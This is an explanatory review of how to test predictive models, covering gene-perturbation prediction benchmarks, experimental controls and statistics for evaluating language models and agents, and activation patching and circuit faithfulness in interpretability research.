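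The measurement destroys the cell, so researchers can't observe the same cell before and after a perturbation. Instead, they average the profiles of all the cells with a given perturbation and subtract the average profile of untreated control cells. The difference is the effect a model has to predict.

A model that reliably predicted the effects of perturbing genes would save a great deal of laboratory work. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million possible pairs, far more than any laboratory can test. The models learn from some perturbations, so a test holds out particular genes, particular pairs or a whole cell line (a population of cells that laboratories can grow indefinitely).

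### Seven deep models against simple sums

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven neural networks. Five of them (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) were foundation models, which are first trained on the profiles of many cells and then adapted to a task. scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed to predict the effects of gene perturbations, so the researchers added a linear step to turn their output into predicted expression. The other two networks were GEARS, which uses known relations between genes, and CPA.

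The test of new combinations used a screen that activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes in K562 leukaemia cells. The networks trained on the results for all the single genes and 62 of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random divisions of the pairs and measured error as the distance between the predicted and observed profiles over the 1,000 most active genes.

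The additive baseline sums the effects of perturbing each gene alone. On the logarithmic scale used for expression, if a gene's level is 5 in control cells, 6 after perturbing A and 7 after perturbing B, the baseline predicts 6 + 7 − 5 = 8 for the pair. It uses no data on pairs. Every network had a substantially larger error than this baseline, and the overall result was the same with other gene selections and with a correlation score.

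An interaction is a departure from the sum of the individual effects, so a baseline that adds those effects cannot predict one. In the full data, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. None of the networks identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from the control cells.

This baseline can find interactions because the test counts a prediction as an interaction when it is far enough from the sum of the two separate effects. If two perturbations separately raise a gene by 1 and 2, the sum is 3, and a prediction of 0 differs from it by 3. The baseline therefore flags genes with large separate effects, and some of these do respond to the pair by less than the sum. The networks also mostly predicted effects smaller than the sum. They rarely predicted larger ones, and were even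 more rarely right when they did.

For new targets, the researchers used three screens that turned genes down, two in K562 cells and one in RPE1 cells, which come from the retina. They left out CPA, which cannot predict unseen perturbations, and scFoundation, whose required genes were mostly missing from the data. One baseline predicted the average profile over all training perturbations. Another was a linear model,

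Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b,

where Y holds the expression profiles and b is their average. Each row of G describes a measured gene with ten numbers, each row of P describes a perturbed gene in the same way, and W is a small matrix fitted to the data. The ten numbers come from how a gene's own activity varied across the training perturbations, so the model has them even for a gene that nobody perturbed in training.

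No network consistently beat either baseline. The most accurate method was the same linear model with P taken from a different screen, which in two of the three tests came from the other cell line. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues conclude that learning from other perturbation data helped, while pretraining on large cell atlases gave only a small benefit. The comparison is not quite even, because the different screen may already include the held-out gene, in which case the target is not new and at most the context is.

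Earlier reports of success used weaker baselines. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, for example, included a baseline that predicted no change. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the linear model in scGPT's original evaluation also seems to have predicted no change for any unseen perturbation.

### Why the average response scores well

Turning down any one of many genes slows a cell's growth and activates its stress responses. A model can predict this shared response without knowing which gene was turned down.

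Suppose an experiment measures six genes, and the average effect in the training data is (−2, −2, 2, 2, 0, 0). A held-out perturbation has this shared effect plus a specific one on the last two genes, giving (−2, −2, 2, 2, 1, −1). A model that predicts (−1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1) gets the specific effect right but predicts the shared effect at half its true size.

| Prediction | Squared error | Correlation with the true effect | Correlation after subtracting the average effect |
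|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | undefined | 0 |
| Average effect | 2 | 0.94 | undefined |
| Model with the specific effect | 4 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

The average has a lower squared error than the model, although it contains no information about this perturbation, and their ordinary correlations are nearly the same. Only the last column clearly shows whether a prediction captures the specific effect. The average has no score there because the subtraction reduces it to zero.

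Viñas Torné and colleagues (2026), in *Systema*, found that simple averages over perturbed cells also do well on real data, performing about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets. They therefore recommend judging a prediction relative to the other perturbations rather than to control cells.

### The reply from better-calibrated metrics

A network may tie with an average because the metric doesn't separate good predictions from averages. Miller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that this is mostly what happened. They calibrated 13 metrics on 14 datasets by checking how well each separated an uninformative prediction from a positive control, a prediction that should score well. Squared error and the ordinary correlation of effects were often poorly calibrated. On well-calibrated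 metrics, deep models beat the average, the no-change prediction and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive baseline for pairs.

When measurements are noisy, squared error can favor the average effect over an actual repeat of the experiment. In the six-gene example, the average effect has a squared error of 2. Suppose a laboratory repeats the experiment and uses the new measurements as its prediction. If random errors in the repeat add more than 2 to the squared error, the average scores better. Real profiles cover thousands of genes, so the noise accumulates, but only a tiny fraction of genes change meaningfully, as *Needles in the Haystack* points out.

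Giving more weight to the genes that changed reduces this problem but creates another. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, object that a score restricted to the most affected genes contains no negative examples. A model could then predict large changes in unaffected genes without losing points. They also warn that it is unclear what counts as a good baseline once the tester has subtracted the average perturbation.

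The networks may have learned something specific about each perturbation despite their poor squared errors. But an uninformative baseline is easy to beat, and a laboratory choosing between methods would still want to know whether a linear model trained on the same perturbations does as well.

### Comparisons from 2026

*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 metrics. For single-gene perturbations new to the models, the correlation between predicted and observed expression exceeded 0.95 on most datasets, with little difference between methods. Weak perturbations scored best on this measure because a cell that has barely changed still resembles the control cells. When the researchers instead scored the change from the controls, strong perturbations scored higher than weak ones.

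One deep model, PerturbNet, was clearly the best at identifying which genes a perturbation affects, with an average overlap of 0.56 between the predicted and true lists. It also led on this measure for gene pairs. On other measures, simple additive and linear models often beat the networks on pairs if at least one gene was familiar. Whether deep models beat simple ones therefore depends on the model and on what the user wants to predict.

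*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six predictors and three baselines on both random hold-outs and hold-outs chosen to be unlike the training data. With dissimilar cancer cell lines, the overlap between the predicted and true lists of the 50 most affected genes fell by 21%, while the correlation of effects fell by only 3%. With dissimilar target genes, the overlap fell by 23% but the squared error improved by about 10%, so a tester who looked only at squared error would have concluded that the harder test was easier.

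The same benchmark divides held-out pairs by how many of their genes appeared in training. For the most strongly affected genes, the models predicted the wrong direction of change about 36% of the time when neither gene in the pair had appeared in training, 29% when one had and 23% when both had. Even when both had, no model's overlap score reached 0.20.

A model can also predict the direction of a change well but its size poorly, or the reverse. For new drugs, two of the models predicted the direction correctly for about 81% of affected genes, but their predicted responses were less than 30% of the true size. A linear model got the overall size nearly right but was correct about the direction only 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

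*AmbiModBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the score of the training average, computed from the same split, from every result. On RPE1 cells, a standard regression method beat the average by 2.31 percentage points (95% interval 1.45 to 3.18) in predicting the direction of change for the 100 most affected genes. This is a real gain in information about the target, but it amounts to only about two more genes in a hundred. There was no gain on K562 cells, and the result on a dataset of gene activations was too uncertain to show whether there was one. These tests used mostly simple predictors, so they don't settle how well foundation models do.

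Huang and colleagues also tested whether each metric detects when the right changes are assigned to the wrong genes. Two common distances fail this test because they compare only the overall distribution of changes. In the six-gene example, a prediction that listed the true effects in reverse order would be wrong for four of the six genes, but both distances would still give it a perfect score.

### Cell lines that the model has never seen perturbed

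Drug developers would benefit most from models that work in new contexts, since most cell types have never been through a large screen. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, built its State model for this purpose. Nexithon Technologies' *Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (2026) describes its two parts. One used data from 167 million unperturbed cells to learn how to represent cells. The other used data from more than 100 million perturbed cells in 70 cell lines to learn how perturbations change those representations.

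Linear methods remain strong competitors even here. Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, describe an earlier method, COMPASS, that outperformed State, GEARS and scGPT on unseen cell lines. It models the effect of perturbing gene p in cell line ℓ as

effect ≈ β × u + g,

where u is the line's shared response, β is how strongly this perturbation triggers it, and g is a part specific to the gene and the same in every line. Their own linear method, BiPert, lets each cell line alter several parts of the response instead of one. It outperformed other methods that use no outside biological knowledge.

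A version of BiPert for sparse data starts from a perturbation's average effect in the known cell lines and corrects it using as few as ten perturbations measured in the new line. Because it needs measurements from the new line, its results do not show what a model can do in a context with none.

Other results are mixed. In *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026), models trained on three cell lines predicted effects in a fourth. A linear model reached a correlation of 0.515, against 0.460 for the best deep model. The linear model described genes using a language model, whose training text may have included published results of such screens. *PerturbDiff* (2026), by contrast, reports a deep model that beat all baselines on nearly all metrics on two very large datasets, though it came second on a smaller one.

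The choice of baseline can change which model comes out ahead, even within a single article. In *OCCAM* (2026), a new deep model led in 8 of 12 comparisons with other trained models, but in only 5 once simple baselines were included. When it predicted missing gene effects in a familiar liver cell line, it clearly beat a sensible baseline, with a correlation of 0.40 compared with 0.23 for copying the same gene's effects from other lines. But in H1 embryonic stem cells, which were absent from the predictor's training data, all five deep models had expression errors at least ten times as large as those of a baseline that returned the control average.

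The Virtual Cell Challenge, an annual competition run by Arc Institute, has moved towards this harder hold-out. In 2025, entrants received data on the effects of 150 perturbations in the same cell type used for the test. *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) requires models to predict the effects of turning down listed genes in six cell lines, using only the cells' unperturbed state. The models must not have been trained on perturbation data from those lines, and Arc released no training set.

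Illumina (2026), a maker of sequencing machines, won the Arc virtual cell competition against about 1,500 competitors with a new algorithm and its own atlas of perturbations in more than 200 cell lines. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives the winning score as 0.4399 and, in its headline, reports that the top seven teams all used real experiments to find answers. The score combines several metrics, so it does not mean that 44% of the predictions were right. Illumina's rivals did not all train on the same atlas, so the result does not show how much of the win came from the algorithm and how much from the data.

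Similarity between cell types does not reliably indicate how hard a new context will be. Li and colleagues found that immune responses transferred well even between very different cells when the underlying response was the same, while drug effects sometimes transferred poorly between similar ones. No method was dependable across cell types. Testers should therefore hold out several contexts, including some that look similar to the training cells but respond differently.

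### How a hold-out leaks

A hold-out leaks when information about its outcomes reaches the model another way, often through related genes. Many proteins work together in complexes, and turning down the gene for any member of a complex tends to have similar effects. If a random split puts one of these genes in the test set and the others in training, a model can pass the test by repeating the training effects of the others.

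Huang and colleagues derive how well copying can work. Suppose the effects of two genes never differ by more than L times the distance between the genes' descriptions. If the nearest training gene is at distance δ, then copying its measured effect gives an expected squared error of at most

L²δ² + v,

where v is the noise in that measurement. With a close relative in the training set, δ is small, and copying may do well without any model of the mechanism.

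*PertReason* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026) limits this by grouping genes by their known relations and holding out whole groups. It counts a drug as new if more than 10% of its targets belong to the held-out groups. Whether a split this strict is needed depends on the claim. A laboratory that only wants to fill gaps in well-studied complexes can reasonably use a random split, but it shouldn't present passing the test as evidence about unfamiliar genes.

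Repeated tuning against the held-out set can also inflate the score. Suppose a modeller tries 100 equally good versions, and chance shifts each one's held-out score. If these shifts are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 0.02, the highest-scoring version will appear about 0.05 better than it is, on average.

The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge guarded against this by splitting its held-out perturbations. According to BiopharmaTrend (2025), organisers used 50 to score a public leaderboard during the competition and kept another 100 for the final test. Entrants could tune to the first set without compromising the second. A whole field can also gradually tune to its test sets by reusing them. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, for example, used datasets on which the developers of GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation had already reported results. Anyone who designs a new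 model after reading those results has learned something from the test sets.

A fresh test set doesn't help if modellers tune to a flawed metric. In *CellRFT*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model directly on the scores that benchmarks use, and all 13 reported metrics improved on one dataset. But they found that training on one metric could make others worse. A tester who suspects this kind of tuning should include a measure that the modeller did not optimise.

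Using the same control cells for the training and test data also leaks information. Suppose a gene's true level in control cells is 5, but by chance the sample of control cells gives 6. Every perturbation that doesn't affect this gene will seem to lower it by 1, in both the training and the test data. A model that has learned this false effect is rewarded on the test for predicting it. The tester can prevent this by using separate groups of control cells to calculate the training and test effects.

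Separate controls do not remove distortions that affect a whole batch, such as those from processing all the perturbed cells on a different day from the controls. To account for these, the tester has to hold out an entire batch or, better, another laboratory's experiment. Mao and colleagues trained models on four datasets of K562 cells from two studies and tested them on the same cell type from a third. The models predicted the direction of change correctly only 57.4% of the time. Adjusting the training data to match the third study's control cells raised this to between 61.4% and 63.0%. The adjustment was legitimate because it used none of the third study's perturbed cells.

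Leakage from the test data usually helps a model, so it is more reason to doubt a pass than a failure. To run UCE and scBERT on the gene pairs, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues gave them the perturbed genes' actual expression levels from the test data. Both models still did worse than a baseline that adds the effects of perturbing each gene alone.

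## Adding controls and enough trials

A tester can misread a result even with a well-chosen intervention, a fair hold-out and a suitable baseline. Suppose the tester edits one fact in a patient's record, and a language model's treatment advice stays the same. The model may not have used the fact, or the edit may have failed to change it. If the advice changes, the model may have used the new fact, or it may react that way to any edit. The tester may also have evidence that points only one way, have picked the comparison after seeing the results, or have mistaken chance for an effect. Each possibility calls for a different control.

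### Checking that the intervention took effect

*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) tested six language models on 224 cancer cases. A program changed one fact in a patient's record, and another language model judged whether the recommended treatment changed as Turk specified beforehand. A response scored 0 for no change, 0.5 for only acknowledging the new fact, and 1 for the right update.

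One family of edits was meant to delete mentions of biomarkers, the measurable features of a tumour that guide the choice of drug. Of 153 eligible edits, 73 changed nothing because the program's search pattern found no text to delete. Turk dropped those 73, and GPT-5 averaged 0.41 on the other 80. If the 73 unchanged records had counted as failures to respond, its average would have been 0.21.

Comparing the text before and after an edit catches edits that do nothing, but not those that change the words and leave the facts in place. If the program deletes an operation from the record but later notes still call the patient "post-op", a sensible reader would assume a clerical error. Some edits also produced impossible patients, for example by adding curative surgery to the record of someone whose cancer had already spread. Three medical annotators reviewed 49 results from the surgery edits,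 and at least one of them judged the scenario incoherent in 29.

All six models averaged about 0.17 or less on the surgery edits, which Turk calls a universal blind spot. But the scoring rule gives 0 to a model that rightly keeps its advice unchanged when the record is incoherent. Scores stayed low after Turk removed the incoherent cases, but only 20 cases remained, one to five per model. The evidence for a universal failure is therefore weak.

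With agents, models that act over many steps, the intervention may never reach the model. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, used a simulated security task that required an agent to find a value early on and use it much later. Agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed and seemed unable to retain the value, so the researchers tried reminding them of it. Both runs got far enough to receive a message in only two of five matched pairs, and all four of those runs succeeded, with or without the reminder. Most failures had occurred before the agent saw the value.

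Manipulation checks matter most when a test finds no effect. Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026), in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, gave speech-recognition models the names and local terms that speakers used in old taped interviews. For the better of the two models, the median change in the share of words transcribed wrongly was 0.6 percentage points. Such a small change could also have meant that the extra text never reached the model, so the researchers compared the logged length of all 420 prompts with the expected length and found no mismatch. They also found that some rare listed words, such as "hostler", appeared only in transcripts made with the extra text.

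### Separating the change from the disturbance

Language models sometimes change their answers after edits that should make no difference. *perturber* (2026) gives examples from a set of science questions in which a doubled space or a typo turned a right answer into a wrong one. So a changed answer is poor evidence that a model has used the new information in an edit, unless a placebo edit changes fewer answers. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends a placebo that paraphrases the text without changing its meaning and alters about the same fraction of it as the real edit.

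Shao and colleagues used a placebo in their next experiment. Their agents seemed to be trying the wrong kind of connection and so never found the value. The researchers ran each simulated environment three times: with no message (the baseline), with a message explaining which service used which protocol (the rescue), and with a useless message of the same length (the placebo). The agent found the value in 83 of 87 environments with the rescue message and in 57 of 87 with the placebo.

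The baseline runs show whether a message of any kind helps. A pilot with five environments was too small to answer this. In the pilot, the agent found the value four times with the placebo and twice with no message, which suggested that a message helps. But in the larger study, it found the value 55 of 85 times with the placebo and 62 of 85 times with no message.

The researchers then repeated the study, with the same messages, on the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash. This time the agent did worse with the rescue message, finding the value in 72 of 91 environments, compared with 90 of 91 with the placebo. A diagnosis that holds for one model can therefore fail for its successor.

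Sometimes the best control is to make the same change in a different place. *I-SAFE* (Tarantino, Auricchio and Giudici, 2026) studied three neural networks that predict whether a drug will bind to a kinase, a type of protein. These drugs typically attach at a region called the binding pocket, so a network with the right structure should treat the amino acids there differently from the rest. For each protein, the researchers masked the amino acids in the pocket, or swapped them for chemically similar ones, and did the same to an equal number outside it.

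Their main score measures how well the predictions for 3,044 drug–protein pairs keep their order after the change:

score = 1 − √(smallest squared change possible after reshuffling / actual squared change)

"Reshuffling" means reassigning the new predictions among the pairs to bring them as close as possible to the old ones. If three predictions go from 1, 2, 3 to 2, 3, 4, reshuffling can't bring them any closer and the score is 0. If they go to 3, 2, 1, reshuffling restores the original values and the score is 1.

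| Network | Accuracy at ranking pairs (AUROC) | Score, pocket changed | Score, outside changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDTA | 0.907 | 0.768 | 0.755 |
| TAPB | 0.882 | 0.443 | 0.507 |
| DeepConvDTI | 0.876 | 0.512 | 0.466 |

Only TAPB kept the order better when the change was inside the pocket. DeepConvDTI kept it better when the change was outside, and DeepDTA, the most accurate, showed no clear difference. Without the outside changes, DeepConvDTI's 0.512 could have looked like a fairly orderly response to the pocket.

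The matching is imperfect, because the amino acids outside the pocket may differ in arrangement as well as role. The score also doesn't measure the size of the response, so a network that barely reacted to the pocket could still score 0. TAPB's result is evidence that it responds differently to the pocket than to the rest of the protein, but not that it has learned how drugs bind.

A tester can also damage an input and then repair it. Pan and Chen (2026), in *The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision*, did this with SciValidityBench, a benchmark that gives language models the history of an experiment and asks how they may legitimately use its result. Pan and Chen corrupted the part of the record that settled the question, then either restored it exactly or made the same type of edit somewhere irrelevant. If any tidying of the text helped, both edits would help equally.

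Across four small open models, exact repair produced more valid decisions than irrelevant repair, by an average of 18.6 percentage points. The difference was 32.8 points for Gemma 3 12B, 26.9 for Qwen3 14B and 15.0 for Mistral 7B, but −0.3 for Phi-3.5-mini. On tasks about whether a result came from a planned analysis, the difference was below one point for all four models. They may have ignored the restored information or managed equally well without it.

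### Testing a suspected cause in both directions

Suppose a reading from a cell is too high because one gene is stuck at full activity, and blocking gene H lowers the reading. H could be the stuck gene, or it could be healthy and passing on the effect of another gene. Turning H up helps to distinguish these cases. The reading stays the same if H is already stuck at its maximum, but rises further if H is healthy and below its maximum.

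Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, gave AI agents problems of this kind. Each was a simulated network of 20 genes with one hidden fault, which the agent had to name before proposing a repair. Seven language models each worked on 60 networks. Diagnostic accuracy was 0.71 in sessions where the agent had pushed the true cause both up and down, and 0.04 in sessions where the agent had pushed it in only one direction. In the 108 sessions where the agent never tested the true cause, the diagnosis was always wrong.

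The same pattern held for all seven models, but it is only an association because the agents chose their own experiments. An agent that already suspected the right gene was probably more likely to test it thoroughly. Measuring how much the second direction helps would require randomly assigning agents to test their suspected gene in one direction or both.

More evidence alone might not have been enough to identify the faults. Even when the agents had run at least one experiment that could separate the true fault from a rival, they named the fault correctly only 30% of the time. The researchers also gave all seven models the same experimental logs and two candidate faults to choose between. Accuracy was 88% to 100% when the log included what each candidate predicted for every experiment, and 51% to 74% when the models had to work out the predictions themselves. This supports writing down each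 candidate's predictions before looking at the results.

A successful repair is weaker evidence of understanding than a correct diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 networks of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. Gogleva and colleagues scored a repair that changed nothing, and it averaged 0.15 out of 1. In three of the 20 networks, the abnormal reading was so close to the healthy range that noise alone could move it into that range. An earlier version of the scoring program could give two-thirds of the marks for doing nothing, until a reviewer noticed the mistake.

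Changing the correct answer in a multiple-choice test exposes a model that always gives the same one. In one set of Pan and Chen's tasks, the right decision depended on whether a researcher had seen the outcome before fixing the analysis plan. Mistral 7B was right 51% of the time on the original histories. When reordering the events changed the correct decision, the model changed its decision to match in only about one of 80 pairs.

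### Fixing the test in advance

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Pan and Chen describe two notebooks with the same p-value, 0.03. In one, the researcher chose the outcome and sample size beforehand. In the other, the researcher looked at 20 outcomes and stopped when one crossed the threshold for significance. With 20 independent outcomes and no real effect, the chance that at least one gives p = 0.03 or lower is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

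Preregistration guards against this. The tester records the hypothesis, the intervention, the scoring rule and the analysis in a dated document before collecting the results. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments with AI especially need it because researchers can easily try another model, prompt or setting until something works. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) adds that pass criteria written in ordinary language are easy to reword afterwards. Its preregistration therefore included the exact prompts and the scripts for judging the responses.

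A preregistered plan offers little protection if the researcher has already tried the test on the same model. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose running the final test on the first suitable model released after the preregistration. They tried 11 setups on tasks with no real effect, such as finding AI-written peer reviews among reviews from 2020. Setups that produced a false finding on one model did not produce one on the next model about 73% of the time. In their preregistered test, six of seven such setups produced no false finding on the new model. The proposal doesn't suit claims about one particular model, which a tester would need to check with new items instead.

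Plans rarely cover everything. In the main study by Shao and colleagues, five of the placebo runs crashed, and the plan had no rule for crashes. The researchers excluded those runs before looking at any outcomes, then showed that the conclusion would hold whatever results the missing runs had produced. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) followed a stricter rule, under which any recorded deviation from the plan made every claim "descriptive only".

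Testers should also separate planned comparisons from ones added later. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports 40 comparisons, 28 of them planned in writing. Correcting for multiple tests across only the planned comparisons leaves one more significant result than correcting across all 40.

Preregistration also preserves mistakes, such as the scoring rule that gave no credit for rejecting an incoherent patient record. Turk kept the original scores and reported the incoherent cases alongside them, so readers can judge how much the rule distorted the results.

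### How many items are enough

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 items correctly before a change and 80 after it. To test whether the drop could be due to chance, the tester needs to know whether the model answered each item correctly before and after the change.

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 76 | 14 |
| Wrong before | 4 | 6 |

The 82 items with the same result both times carry no information about a difference. If the change had no systematic effect, each of the other 18 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test uses this fact. If b items go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the statistic is

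(b − c) / √(b + c) = (14 − 4) / √18 ≈ 2.4.

A value beyond about 1.96 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level. With so few changed items, an exact p-value is safer. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* calculates it by doubling the chance of four or fewer heads in 18 tosses, which gives p = 0.03.

If the tester treats the paired answers as two separate groups, the standard error of the difference is √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.05, and the statistic is 0.10/0.05 = 2.0. This calculation assumes that success on an item before the change is unrelated to success after it. Under that assumption, about 26 items would be expected to switch between success and failure, but only 18 did. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) calls an unpaired test on paired data invalid and less powerful.

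With half the items and the same proportions, seven items go from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. The statistic falls to 5/√9, or about 1.7, and the exact p-value rises to 0.18. The drop is still 10 percentage points, but it is no longer statistically significant. The dispute over GSM-Symbolic, a set of altered arithmetic problems discussed later, is also partly about whether falls in score exceed chance.

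The statistic depends on the number of changed items as well as the size of the drop. If 30 items had gone from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the drop would again be 10 points, but the statistic would be 10/√50, or 1.4. *The Cost of Language* (2026) therefore points out that sample-size formulas for separate groups don't apply to paired items. If a tester expects 14% of items to change one way and 4% the other, about 140 items give an 80% chance of a significant result, whereas the formula for separate groups would give about 200. With 100 items, that chance is roughly two in three, and with 50 it is below 40%.

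These expected percentages usually come from a pilot. Shao and colleagues chose 92 environments based on a pilot in which the rescue and placebo runs differed in only one of five pairs. The pilot's limited evidence turned out not to matter because the effect was large. In the main study, 32 of the 87 usable pairs differed, 29 favouring the rescue message and three favouring the placebo.

For a claim about structure, the tester should compare the real edit with the placebo, using the same calculation for both. The tester should also count changes in both directions, from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Suppose a model gets each item right 90% of the time, at random. If the tester keeps only the items the model answered correctly and asks them again without any edit, about one in ten answers will now be wrong. Repeated runs help measure this noise. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a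 Learning Task* (2026) ran each original and each edited prompt ten times, and used only prompts that produced the same answer in at least 70% of the original runs.

Cochran and colleagues saw the need for repeats only after finding a median change of 0.6 percentage points from one transcript per condition. They then transcribed four of the recordings five more times in each condition. For the same model, the difference with and without the extra text ranged from −10.2 to +25.0 points. With one transcript per condition, they could not have detected an effect as small as 0.6 points. More transcripts would reduce this noise but would not add new speakers, and the 19 recordings came from only eight interviewees.

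## Intervening on activations inside a network

In most of the tests so far, the model was a neural network and the system was something outside it, such as a city or a cell. Researchers who study how networks work have the same problem, but for them the model under test is their explanation of the network, and the network is the system that explanation must predict.

Researchers can overwrite any of a network's activations and rerun it on the same input as often as they like, so they can find out what would have happened in a particular run if that activation had been different. Biologists can't do this with a cell after measuring its RNA, because the measurement destroys the cell. The hard part is choosing interventions that distinguish a correct explanation from competing ones.

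### Copying an activation from one run to another

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network small enough to check by hand. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1.

Suppose a researcher believes that the output depends on A only. Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, can test this:

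1. Run the network on a source input, X = 1, and record A, which is 1.
2. Run it on a target input, X = 0. Both units are 0, and so is the output.
3. Run it on X = 0 again, but overwrite A with the recorded 1. The output is now 1.
4. Compare this with the explanation's prediction. If the output depends on A only, it should be 1, so the explanation passes.

When the researcher swaps the source and the target, copying A = 0 into a run on X = 1, the explanation predicts an output of 0. But the output stays at 1 because B is still 1.

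| Run | Actual output | "A only" | "B only" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0, no change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1, no change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 1, A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, B set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three explanations fit the unmodified network perfectly, and each wrong one also fits the results of two of the four interventions. If a researcher arrived at "A only" by copying A = 1 into runs on X = 0, repeating that patch would never show that the explanation is wrong. The held-out test must use another kind of intervention, such as the reverse patch or a patch on B.

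### Circuits and how researchers test them

A circuit is the set of units and connections that, according to an explanation, produces a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit's faithfulness by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains.

The result can depend on how the tester disables the rest of the network. In the small network, setting B to 0 leaves a circuit containing only A that gives the right output for both inputs. Setting B to 1 makes the output always 1, so the same circuit fails when X = 0. Published circuits have this problem too. A 2024 forum post, *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, lists six ways such experiments differ and re-examines three circuits found in language models. Two of them proved much less faithful than reported when tested more precisely. One completes sentences such as "When Mary and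 John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and the other fills in documentation for computer code.

Interchange interventions extend patching to test explanations that take the form of an algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm first computes S, the sum of the first two. The target input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. If the tester copies the activations that supposedly hold S from the source run into the target run, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

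Networks often spread a variable over many units. A method called distributed alignment search therefore looks for a rotation of a layer's activations that gathers the variable into a few coordinates. If h is the list of activations, the patched list is

Q⁻¹[(I − D)Qh(target) + DQh(source)],

where Q is the rotation, D keeps only the coordinates assigned to the variable, and I − D keeps the others. The method learns Q from examples of the outputs the algorithm predicts after a swap, so the tester has to measure accuracy on new swaps.

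Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. In the addition example, inputs starting 1, 2 and inputs starting 0, 3 both give S = 3, so exchanging the activations for S should leave the output unchanged. The method can't test a claim if no other input in the dataset has the required property. It also checks only that behaviour stays the same. One of its developers considered adding interventions that should change the behaviour, but worried that they would push the network off-distribution, where even a correct explanation of how it normally works might fail.

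### Choosing between circuits in a toy network

A 2026 series of forum posts that includes *comparing across possible worlds* shows how hard it can be to identify a circuit even in a tiny network. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of two units each to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They could list every subcircuit, meaning every selection of units and connections, and several gave the right answer for all four possible inputs. The researchers also tested noisy inputs and unusually large ones, such as 10 in place of 1, but still couldn't tell which of the two leading candidates, subcircuits 34 and 44, was better.

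The researchers then overwrote activations. They changed units inside a subcircuit in the same way in both the subcircuit and the full network, and compared the effects. Units outside the subcircuit exist only in the full network, so changing them should make no difference if the subcircuit fully explains the network's behavior.

| Units changed | Values used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the subcircuit | normal | 34 matched the full network slightly better than 44 |
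| Inside the subcircuit | extreme | most subcircuits passed |
| Outside the subcircuit | normal | 34 and 44 both passed |
| Outside the subcircuit | extreme | every subcircuit failed |

Extreme values probably failed to separate the subcircuits because the units saturate. Each unit applies the tanh function, which gives 0.76 for an input of 1, 0.995 for an input of 3 and almost exactly 1 for an input of 10. When the inputs are large, the units give nearly the same output however they are wired, so the outputs of different subcircuits barely differ.

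The failures in the last row are harder to interpret, because the excluded units may contribute something that the subcircuits lack, or the extreme values may have made those units matter in a way they never do in normal operation. Subcircuit 34 had the best average over the four tests, though its lead over 44 came almost entirely from the small difference in the first row.

Patching gave a clearer result. The researchers ran the network on the original input and on a corrupted one, then copied the activations of either the whole subcircuit or everything outside it from one run to the other.

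| Part copied | Direction | Output if the subcircuit is the whole explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Subcircuit | original into corrupted | becomes correct |
| Subcircuit | corrupted into original | becomes wrong |
| Everything else | original into corrupted | stays wrong |
| Everything else | corrupted into original | stays correct |

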